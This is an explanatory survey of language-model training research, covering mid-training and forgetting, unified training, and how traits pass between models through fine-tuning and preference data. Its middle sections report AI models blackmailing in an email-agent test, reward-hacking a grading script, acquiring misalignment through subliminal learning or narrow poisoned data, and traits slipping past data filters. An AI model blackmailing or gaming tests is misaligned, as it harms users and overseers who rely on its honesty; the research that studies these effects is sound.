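The first term is positive when the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that lowering one loss raises the other. The second depends on the size of the new stage's step. In the one-parameter example, η = 0.5 and L = 1. When the −1 stage begins with the parameter at 0.5, the gradients of the earlier and new losses are −0.5 and 1.5, so the first term is 0.375 and the second is 0.281. The step moves the parameter to −0.25 and raises the earlier loss by 0.656, the sum of the two terms.

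Over a whole stage, the second terms add up to at most Lη times the amount by which the later loss can still fall. Mid-training should reduce this amount by lowering that loss before fine-tuning begins. The formula excludes forgetting during mid-training, so mid-training could still increase total forgetting.

Mid-training usually reduced forgetting slightly in experiments by Liu and colleagues. They trained models with up to a billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly general web text. Adding 12% mathematics partway through lowered the largest model's loss after fine-tuning from 0.942 to 0.851 on school mathematics and from 3.134 to 3.018 on web text. Adding 20% code lowered the loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888 and barely changed the loss on web text. Mixtures that did not match the fine-tuning task made little difference.

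Mixing also worked better than switching entirely to specialised text. A 160-million-parameter model trained on a mix containing 20% code had a Python loss of 2.134 after fine-tuning, compared with 2.219 for a model switched late to 100% code. Its loss on web text was also lower, at 5.079 compared with 5.369. The model that switched had trained on nearly twice as much code, about 45 billion tokens compared with 23 billion, but it had started on code much later, which may account for part of the difference.

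Liu and colleagues tested timing directly and found that it had a large effect. A data mix with 80% code gave the best results on code when it was introduced early, but did substantially worse than a mix with 10% code when introduced after 105 billion tokens of pretraining. They suggest that a model becomes less adaptable as pretraining goes on, so a developer can't make up for a late start by using a larger share of code.

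*Physics of Language Models* (2026) also recommends including reasoning examples from an early stage. In its experiments with 8-billion-parameter models, the simplest two-step reasoning without written working began to appear only after a trillion tokens of pretraining. An example of such reasoning is naming the country where the author of *Middlemarch* was born without first writing down who the author was. Adding such skills later by fine-tuning took about as much training as pretraining itself.

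*PRISM* seems to recommend the opposite. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 77.4% on MATH500 when mid-training came after the model had learned to handle long documents, compared with 65.9% and 61.7% when it started from two earlier checkpoints. However, Runwal and colleagues point out that the later checkpoint may simply have been a better model to begin with. Their experiment compares starting points for a short extra stage, so it does not rule out spreading the same data through pretraining instead.

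Average scores can hide forgetting. In one of the IBM models, the average of six general benchmarks rose only from 66.2 to 66.5 during mid-training. But the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 83.5 to 78.1, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 52.2 to 47.0. An 18-point rise in school mathematics offset these losses. The NVIDIA team found a similar trade-off when choosing a learning rate. At the higher rate, which the team later used for its 500-billion-token run, the base model's MATH-500 score fell from 79.7 to 61.7 after 100 billion tokens, even though a fifth of the data repeated pretraining text. A lower rate kept the score at 78.8 but produced smaller gains after fine-tuning.

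### Why the best base model may not give the best final model

Developers often choose the best-scoring model at each stage and train it further in the next. This can miss the best final model, because a high-scoring model may not be a good starting point for further training.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss, but it can make the model worse after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yano, Kiyono and colleagues kept the rate constant. Their 8-billion-parameter base model scored 0.8 points below the best model with a falling learning rate, but after SFT it was 1.1 points ahead. When they added a mid-training stage between pretraining and SFT, the constant-rate model was 2.1 points behind before SFT and 1.1 points ahead after it. Models with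 a billion parameters showed the same reversal.

The proposed explanation is *sharpness*, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. Lowering the learning rate let the model settle in a part of the loss landscape two to three times as sharp. If a valley has three times the curvature, moving the same distance from the bottom raises the loss three times as much, so fine-tuning may disturb more of what a sharp model has learned. Sharper models tended to score lower after SFT, with a correlation of −0.71, but the correlation came from few models and the final differences were only about a point. The experiments did not include RL.

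Longer pretraining can also make models harder to fine-tune, as Springer and colleagues (2025) found. They call this *overtraining*. According to Liu and colleagues, the problem was worst for mathematics and code, the areas least like web text. Yet Shen and colleagues found that longer pretraining led to better results after RL, both in chess and in a billion-parameter model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The mathematical model was trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, which is not very much for a small model today. Yano and colleagues used 2,000 for one of theirs, and production models can get thousands. Longer pretraining may help up to a point and then start to hurt, or RL may be less sensitive to it than SFT.

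Nemotron-H's MATH500 score fell by 5 points after mid-training, before RL raised it to 83.0. A developer who judged mid-training by its immediate results would probably have rejected it. However, IBM Research gives no score for RL alone, so some of the recovery may not have depended on mid-training. Singhal and colleagues found that tests of base models did not reliably predict results after fine-tuning, so they compared mid-training recipes by giving each model the same short fine-tuning run of 33 billion tokens. This is a practical compromise, but it leaves out RL, and very long SFT can reduce a model's later gains from RL.

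Reinforcement learning (RL) can change which training recipe scores best. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary staged training with several ways of mixing the stages' data. On one set of reasoning puzzles, a staged model had the highest score before RL, but the best mixed-data model overtook it afterwards.

### One objective throughout

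Song and colleagues question whether the stages need to be separate at all. Pretraining, mid-training and SFT already share an objective, which is to make the training text more probable. RL looks different because it maximises a reward. For rewards of 0 or 1, though, a suitable version of RL has the same form. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x, and p(x) its probability of answering correctly. Then

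∇ log p(x) = E[∇ log π(y | x)]

where E is the average over the model's own correct answers. The right-hand side is the update for imitating those answers. To carry it out, the system might sample eight answers to a problem. If two are correct, each gets a weight of 4 and the wrong ones get 0.

All the stages can now use one training rule, and the developer only has to choose how much of each kind of data to include at each point in training. In *unified training*, the sources can overlap, whereas conventional training uses one source at a time and switches abruptly to the next.

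Song and colleagues tried this with a 124-million-parameter model, 20 billion tokens of pretraining text and 510 million tokens of worked puzzles. The unified runs mixed the puzzles into the last part of pretraining and, in most cases, into RL as well. The best unified run solved more puzzles than the best staged run, including puzzles larger than any in training. Before RL, the unified models did about as well on general benchmarks as a model trained only on pretraining text, whereas staged mid-training lowered the scores. But staged training reached higher accuracy at intermediate compute budgets. The team tried many more unified mixtures than staged configurations, which gave unified training more chances to produce a high score.

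The trade-offs were clearer in a 0.76-billion-parameter model with more realistic data. Mixing mid-training text into RL on mathematics preserved more general knowledge and left mathematical accuracy about the same, but it lowered coding accuracy. When the team then ran RL on coding, the unified models started behind the staged model but finished ahead of it, apparently because the mid-training text had kept them easier to train.

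Unified training still requires some ordering. An untrained model almost never solves a problem, so it has no correct answers of its own to imitate, and the RL part of the mixture can begin only after the model has learned something from other data. Song and colleagues also expect that adapting a finished model to a new task will still require a separate stage.

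## Traits passed from teacher to student: Gemini's fine-tuning data

Most of the experiments on the order of stages measured skills such as mathematics. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied where a model's habits come from, including unwanted ones. The team traced two of these habits to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where another model often writes the example responses. Removing the examples that seemed most relevant to a habit did not eliminate it.

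### The stage that sets Gemini's behaviour

In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team applied SFT but no further training to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It compared these with the released versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning (RL).

One group of tests posed dilemmas about safety. Another measured how often a model answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones that looked harmful. In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm, and a second model checked whether it had cheated. The team also gave the models 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio. The SFT-only models scored about the same as the released ones across the tests.

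The result surprised the team, which warns that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested that Gemini's safety RL might simply be weak. Another asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining. This comparison can't answer that, because both versions had the same pretraining.

RL may still have had an influence. If RL gave the teacher a habit, the teacher's responses can pass that habit into the student's SFT data, where it will look like an effect of SFT. The habit of mentioning goblins spread among OpenAI's models partly through reused model outputs.

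### Changing the teacher

If SFT causes a behaviour, the obvious remedy is to filter out the examples that display it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that this often works surprisingly badly. The team studied three traits that it calls hereditary:

- *Date confusion* is when Gemini expresses doubt that the year is really 2026. The team measured how often this happened when Gemini summarised 800 documents dated 2026.
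- *Blackmail* is measured with a modified version of the email-agent test that Claude 4 models sometimes failed.
- *Negative emotion* is the distress in Gemini's replies when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Another model scores its intensity from 0 to 10.

The SFT-only Gemini showed all three, and the team's comparison models did not. But date confusion may be less specific to Google. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post found in a quick test that Google's open Gemma models questioned the date only a little more than a Qwen model from Alibaba.

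To find the cause, the team compared Gemini's fine-tuning with that of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits. Fine-tuning here involves a base model, prompts and responses. The team changed one of these at a time between the two pipelines to see which mattered, a method it calls *post-training diffing*.

The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of responses to them. One set came with the Olmo data and had been written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, wrote the other three. The team then trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set.

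Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not when the other models did. The prompts and the base model were the same each time, so the difference must come from the responses. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and which model wrote the responses made little difference.

A model can avoid blackmail by failing to notice the opportunity. Olmo 3 almost never noticed it, so its not blackmailing is weak evidence about its character. But the Gemini model trained on Olmo's responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, and when it did notice, it was the least likely to use it.

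### Dropping the same prompts

The team next mixed responses from the two sources. When the team chose at random which prompts got Gemini's responses, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail emerged with fewer Gemini responses than date confusion did.

The team then chose prompts by subject, selecting the 734 out of 10,000 for which at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. They tried using Gemini's responses for only these prompts, using Olmo's responses for only these prompts, and leaving these prompts out.

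| Date-related prompts | All other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Present |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's responses | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo's responses | Absent |

The central result, in the second and third rows, is that replacing 7% of the responses removed the trait, while deleting the same 7% had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts on which one of the models had role-played. The team thinks Gemini blackmails largely because it tends to role-play, so a student that learns to role-play also learns to blackmail.

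Replacing a response does more than deleting an example because it gives the student something different to imitate. When the date-related prompts are deleted, nothing in the data shows how to handle a document from 2026, so the student has to generalise from the remaining examples. The team describes this as nearby behaviour leaking into the gap. Swapping responses is therefore a good way to find a cause, but it is different from filtering.

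Blackmail was also much easier to induce than date confusion. Almost every subset of Gemini responses that the team added to Olmo's data made blackmail more common, including a subset of 89 responses to safety prompts that one of the two models had refused. Those 89 responses made up less than 1% of the data.

### Explanations that the experiments rule out

Google DeepMind lists seven possible reasons why filtering fails. One is that pretraining fixes the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data could remove it. This is wrong for date confusion and blackmail, because training on other teachers' responses removed them. It may be partly right for negative emotion, because Olmo's base model showed significantly less of it than Gemini's after training on the same data.

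Two other possible explanations involve the prompts. They might include nothing like the test situation, leaving the model to behave as it learned to in pretraining. Or certain prompts might distort a model's behaviour whatever the response, as training on many trick questions could make it suspicious of ordinary ones. Neither explains date confusion or blackmail, which appeared and disappeared while the prompts stayed the same. Either could explain negative emotion, but so could frustrated responses that Gemini gives only to its own prompts. The team did not investigate this further.

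The base model may also have learned what Gemini is like from web text. If so, a few examples in which the assistant calls itself Gemini might bring out the whole character, even if the fine-tuning data had no trace of the trait. The three traits should then rise and fall together, but they didn't. That counts against a single "Gemini" character, though not against more complicated versions of this explanation.

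The remaining explanations concern the responses that pass the filter. Some may show the trait too mildly for a filter to catch. The responses may also carry statistical traces of the teacher that are unrelated to their subject, and the student may learn the trait from these, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. Or together they may suggest a kind of assistant that would also have the trait.

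### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a preference for owls from lists of numbers. They instructed a copy of a language model to love owls, then asked it to continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They filtered out every answer that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned the original model, without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists.

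When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose owls much more often than before. A control student, trained on numbers from a model with no owl instruction, did not show the same rise. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the training data was code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. One teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues trained a student on only the teacher's correct and harmless-looking mathematical reasoning, and the student still became misaligned. The trait also passed on when the teacher wrote numbers instead, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the researchers, who read the data themselves, nor the language models they asked could reliably find the hidden traits in it.

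The effect did not appear when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from a teacher based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano affected GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. The effect did appear between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

### Why one step of imitation helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher start from the same model, one small enough step of imitation moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the training data.

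Let θ₀ be the starting weights. Learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, to θ₀ + Δ. Now take any input, such as a request for numbers, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on that input with respect to its weights. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

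δ = η JᵀJΔ

To see whether this agrees with the teacher's own change, take the inner product of the two:

Δ · δ = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. The product is zero only if learning the trait left the teacher's outputs on this input unchanged. Suppose the teacher's change was a gradient step on some loss, such as one that falls when the model names owls. The student's step then also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student never trained on it.

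For example, suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by (3, 1) in some small unit. On the input (1, −2), the teacher's output is 3 − 2 = 1 unit higher than the student's. With η = 0.1, imitation moves the student's weights by (0.1, −0.2). The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the inner product of the two weight changes is 3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is still positive.

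The proof fails at its first step if the teacher and student don't share a starting point. The difference in their outputs then includes everything that distinguished the two models before the teacher learned the trait, and imitation mostly reduces those differences. The proof also covers only a single training step, while real fine-tuning takes many.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows a small image classifier through every step of training. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. After this training, the student read 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

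At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction in which imitation pushed the weights with the direction that would improve digit reading. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps. When they removed only the component that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. A very slight bias, repeated over many steps, had therefore produced nearly all of the improvement in digit reading. This method requires knowing the trait in advance, so it isn't a practical defence against unknown traits.

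How much of a hidden trait reaches the student also depends on the network and on which outputs the student copies. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) mainly studies quantum neural networks but includes classical ones for comparison. The teachers learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the students copied only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on almost none of the error. A small fully connected network passed on about 41% of it, and wider ones passed on less. In this setting, the classical networks kept the two tasks mostly separate, so little of the teacher's change showed in its outputs on digits.

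### Is a shared starting model necessary?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it is not. They repeated the number experiment with small open models, Pythia (160 million parameters) and OLMo (1 billion), and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They also trained control students on numbers from models without the animal preference. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control.

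| Teacher and student | Successful runs (%) | Median rise in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same base model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same base model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and pretraining text | 37 | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

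The 19% in the third row represents 5,010 runs, while chance alone would produce more than 586 such runs only 5% of the time. Transfer between different models is therefore real but usually weak. In Pythia, the strongest cases often required so much training that the student became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but OLMo showed little of this decline.

Explanations of what carries the signal have also had to change. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across responses greatly reduced the effect, which suggested that the effect depended on how the numbers were arranged. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as essentially a random network, in which a preference changes the output in a way that only a network with the same starting weights can trace back. Tang and colleagues instead drew every number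 independently at random, matching only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so these frequencies are evidently enough to carry much of a preference in some models.

Researchers also disagreed about whether the effect depends on the training method. Many fine-tune with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters when it trained all the weights. It also found none with plain gradient descent, which lacks the adjustable step sizes of the usual optimisers. But Tang and colleagues got the effect in Pythia while training all the weights with plain gradient descent,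 at a much higher learning rate. So LoRA isn't necessary, but it may well make the effect easier to produce in larger models.

Tang and colleagues also tested a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, although the researchers had screened the text for references to bears. The teacher's probabilities for animal names transmitted much of the preference, and a filter that checks only the text would not detect this. In one set of tests, leaving those names out of the training loss sharply reduced the transfer.

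These results weaken part of Google DeepMind's case against subliminal learning as the cause of Gemini's traits. The team had argued that the effect should not occur between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash because they started from different weights. Date confusion survived the removal of every date-related prompt, which is, on its face, what subliminal learning would produce. But it survived almost completely, and transfer between models with different starting weights is mostly weak. The students also blackmailed more than their teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did, whereas a trait passed on through faint statistical traces would more likely be weaker in the student.

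### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* starts from obviously bad data, unlike subliminal learning, where the data look harmless. A developer fine-tunes a model on one narrow kind of harmful response, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, and the model then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions, as happened to the models of Tice and colleagues.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* cites a survey, registered before the results were known, in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice could fit its training data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything. In the paper's experiments, models could learn the narrow version, but the general one was more stable and more efficient. This makes some sense, because the narrow version also requires the model to recognise when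 not to behave badly.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into features. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, pushed the model towards misalignment most effectively. It responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text, and also responded to jailbreaks that give the model a new character to play.

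Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this to four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Directly strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them back to nearly normal. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the behaviour. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

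How the prompt presents the bad behaviour matters too. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of *reward hacking*, here programs that pass a grading script by cheating. Every prompt stated that passing the script was the only goal, so cheating amounted to following instructions. The model then gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, the same as without the fine-tuning.

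The researchers then added clean examples with an ordinary prompt until the cheating examples made up 20% of the data. When they tested the new model with the prompt about passing the script, it gave misaligned answers 16% of the time. With an ordinary prompt, the rate did not change.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the undiluted data, the special prompt and the programming task always occur together, so either could account for the misbehaviour, and training tends to link it to the task. The clean examples include the task without the special prompt or the misbehaviour, which leaves only the prompt to link the misbehaviour to. The researchers demonstrated the effect only in small models and with purpose-built data. Still, it creates a general problem for filters, because the same example can be nearly harmless in one dataset and harmful in another, and a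 filter that judges examples one at a time can't detect the difference.

### Choosing a character that fits the data

The *persona selection model* offers one account of all this. It treats fine-tuning as a search for the kind of assistant that would have written the training responses. As in the alignment prior of Tice and colleagues, pretraining gives each character c a weight, and every fine-tuning example then shifts the weights:

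P(c | data) ∝ P(c) · Π P(yᵢ | xᵢ, c)

Here yᵢ is the response to prompt xᵢ, and Π means that the probabilities for all the examples are multiplied together.

Suppose two characters, one that doubts 2026 dates and one that accepts them, start out equally likely. The doubter writes a little more like Gemini, so each of Gemini's responses on other subjects is 1% more probable if the doubter wrote it. After 9,266 of those responses, the odds are 1.01⁹²⁶⁶, or about 10⁴⁰ to 1, in favour of the doubter. Deleting the 734 date-related responses therefore still leaves the doubter far ahead. Replacing them with responses that accept the date, each ten times as probable under the other character, shifts the odds by a factor of 10⁷³⁴, to about 10⁶⁹⁴ to 1 in favour of the character that accepts the date.

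The example reproduces Google DeepMind's central result, but two characters competing like this would produce a sudden switch at some proportion of Gemini data, whereas date confusion rose smoothly. The team counts the smooth rise as mild evidence for explanations of this type, since it suggests that more data increases some continuous quantity. A blend of characters would fit the smooth rise better than a single winning character. That explanation would also have to account for why blackmail, date confusion and negative emotion respond to different changes in the data.

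The simpler explanation, that mild examples escape the filter, is still possible. A response can slightly overstate how current the model's training data are without mentioning any date. A few thousand such responses might teach the student date confusion without it inferring a character. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Reusing what pretraining left behind

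Any of these accounts has to explain how so little fine-tuning can produce such broad changes. Part of the answer may be that fine-tuning mostly uses what the model has already learned in new ways. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. Some of the fine-tuned models had hidden triggers, and others had acquired traits through emergent misalignment or subliminal learning. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had after pretraining.

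A neuron in these models adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. So researchers can often tell what a neuron does and see what fine-tuning has strengthened or weakened. Comparing neurons this way helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models, which is useful when the training data look clean.

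*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* found a similar effect with a useful skill. A version of Meta's Llama trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs often backtracked, abandoning one line of reasoning to try another. A direction already present in the original Llama's internal activity helped trigger this backtracking in the fine-tuned model.

Reuse helps explain why 89 responses could affect blackmail, since the student already knew what blackmail is. It doesn't explain why those responses activated that behaviour, or why harmless-looking numbers activate a preference for owls. Google DeepMind still does not know which examples, or which features of them, pass on a trait despite filtering. For now, its results favour working on the teacher, because a desired behaviour is comparatively easy to pass on once the teacher has it, for instance through RL.

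## Tracing unwanted behaviour to preference data: Olmo

Google DeepMind traced Gemini's habits by changing the responses that the model imitated. In preference training, anything that tends to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones can become a habit. Outsiders can rarely study this because few developers publish their preference data, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data for its Olmo models. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, used these data to predict how preference training would change a model's behaviour, find the examples responsible and test ways to prevent the changes.

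### The mathematics of a preference

The standard model of a comparison, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y). The probability that a judge prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ is

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Only the gap between the rewards matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

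Reinforcement learning with a reward model maximises the average reward minus β times the KL distance from the starting model π₀. This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the solution by substituting r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). Z does not depend on π, and a KL distance is never negative, so the best π is π\*.

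Researchers call this an *exponential tilt* of the starting model. Suppose the starting model has two equally likely responses, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 0.5. After training, the odds in favour of the higher-reward response are e^(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.4 to 1, so its probability rises from 50% to 88%. With β = 1 the odds would be only about 2.7 to 1, and with β = 0.1 about 22,000 to 1.

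*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. The formula for r above expresses the reward in terms of the two language models, and Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the gap into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that needs only the pairs and the two models:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

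The expression inside σ is the *margin*. It starts at 0 and grows as training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In the example, odds of 7.4 to 1 correspond to a margin of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and σ(1) is the same 73% as before. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so nothing in the loss stops the odds from growing past that point, but the learning rate and length of training limit how far the model moves.

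### Learning whatever accompanies the better answer

The label doesn't include a reason. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the reward as several judgements compressed into one number. If cᵢ(x, y) measures how strongly a response expresses concept i, and the concepts are independent, then

log π\*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) · Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + constant

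The developer wanted some of these concepts, such as accuracy, but others, such as length or agreement with the user, may only occur alongside them.

In a hypothetical dataset, judges choose the flattering response three times out of four when only one of the two responses flatters the user. They may have chosen it because its explanation was clearer. If training can't separate flattery from clarity, the reward gap that best fits the labels is ln 3, and with β = 0.5 the tilt multiplies the odds of flattery by 3², or 9. A model that used to flatter half the time would now do so 90% of the time, although the judges chose the flattering response only 75% of the time.

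The way developers build pairs makes such accidents likely. *Dolci*, the preference dataset for Olmo 3, has about 260,000 pairs, many of them built with a method called delta learning. One simple version, illustrated in RLHF Book's *From research to practice*, takes the preferred response from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This is cheap and needs no human judge. But training then rewards any habit more common in the stronger model, such as using bold text or complying readily, as if it were a mark of quality.

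### Predicting the change before training

Bhalla and colleagues looked for these accompanying features before any preference training took place. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Olmo's SFT data and ran the Dolci pairs through it. A sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that revealed the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o, split the model's activity into about 65,000 features. Their main method then has four steps:

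1. Group features that tend to be active together. This produced 814 groups, one of which covers Jewish and Christian religious texts.
2. Sort the pairs into 512 clusters by subject, using the activity in both responses combined.
3. For each pair and feature group, count the features active only in the preferred response, subtract those active only in the rejected one, and divide by the size of the group.
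4. Compare the average score inside a cluster with the average outside it, and keep differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

For example, a group might contain 20 features related to refusing. If 2 are active only in the preferred response and 12 only in the rejected one, the pair scores −0.5. If a cluster of pairs about crime fiction averages −0.3 and the other pairs average 0, the method predicts that training will make the model refuse less often on crime fiction.

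Step 2 does not use information about which response was preferred, because otherwise the clusters would already reflect the difference that step 4 tests. The comparison in step 4 removes effects present across the whole dataset, such as preferred responses activating more features of every kind because they are longer.

The team then trained the model with DPO and measured how its responses changed. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). A second method, which starts from the prompt's subject, reached an R² of 0.58. Its clusters often cover only about 0.1% of the data, so training on them has less effect.

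The figure of 0.9 is impressive, but it applies to internal features on prompts from Dolci itself, and someone still has to work out what a group of features means for behaviour. Sun, Conmy and Engels provide separate support from Olmo 3 7B in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. They found that safety-related values strengthened during SFT and weakened during DPO, and they predicted the changes in values from the DPO data alone with a rank correlation of 0.74.

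Goodfire found some behaviours that nobody would think to test for. One cluster consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The preferred responses contained the story and the rejected ones were refusals. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the team had expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic overall. General tests showed almost no change, but the model had started to praise users who asked nonsensical physics questions.

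### A loss of caution

The most serious prediction was that Dolci would make models more willing to comply with harmful requests. It did so in both models tested, raising the average rate of harmful responses from 12.0% to 13.2% in Olmo 3 7B and from 9.0% to 14.3% in Olmo 3.1 32B. Scores on 17 reasoning and exam tasks improved by 9 and 11 points. The models also answered more harmless requests that they had previously refused, so DPO had made them more compliant in general.

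A low preference loss on unseen pairs would not have revealed this change, because the preference labels sometimes conflicted with the developer's other aim of keeping the refusals the model had learned during SFT. In many of the responsible pairs, the prompt presented a harmful request as fiction, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused.

### Influence functions and their limits

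To find out whether an example caused a behaviour, one could delete it, retrain and compare. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. Suppose the weights θ̂ minimise the average loss over n examples. Removing example z then changes some measured behaviour f by approximately

(1/n) · ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on example z, ∇f measures how the behaviour changes with each weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. H determines how the weights move when z's gradient is removed.

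The simplest case is a model with one weight that learns the average of ten numbers, with half the squared error as its loss. If the average is 5 and one of the numbers is 14, the gradient for that number is 5 − 14 = −9. H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 14 will lower the average by 0.9. Removing it actually lowers the average by 1.0, because the other nine numbers average 4.

The estimate is much less reliable for a language model. With 7 billion weights, H has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of a single loss, but Goodfire's DPO runs started from SFT weights and made only one pass through the data.

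Redundancy also makes influence hard to estimate. If a thousand pairs teach the same habit, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and the sum of their estimated individual effects may not match the effect of removing them all. In DPO, a pair's gradient is scaled by σ(−margin), which shrinks as the model learns the pair, so a pair that helped create the behaviour can have almost no estimated influence at the end of training.

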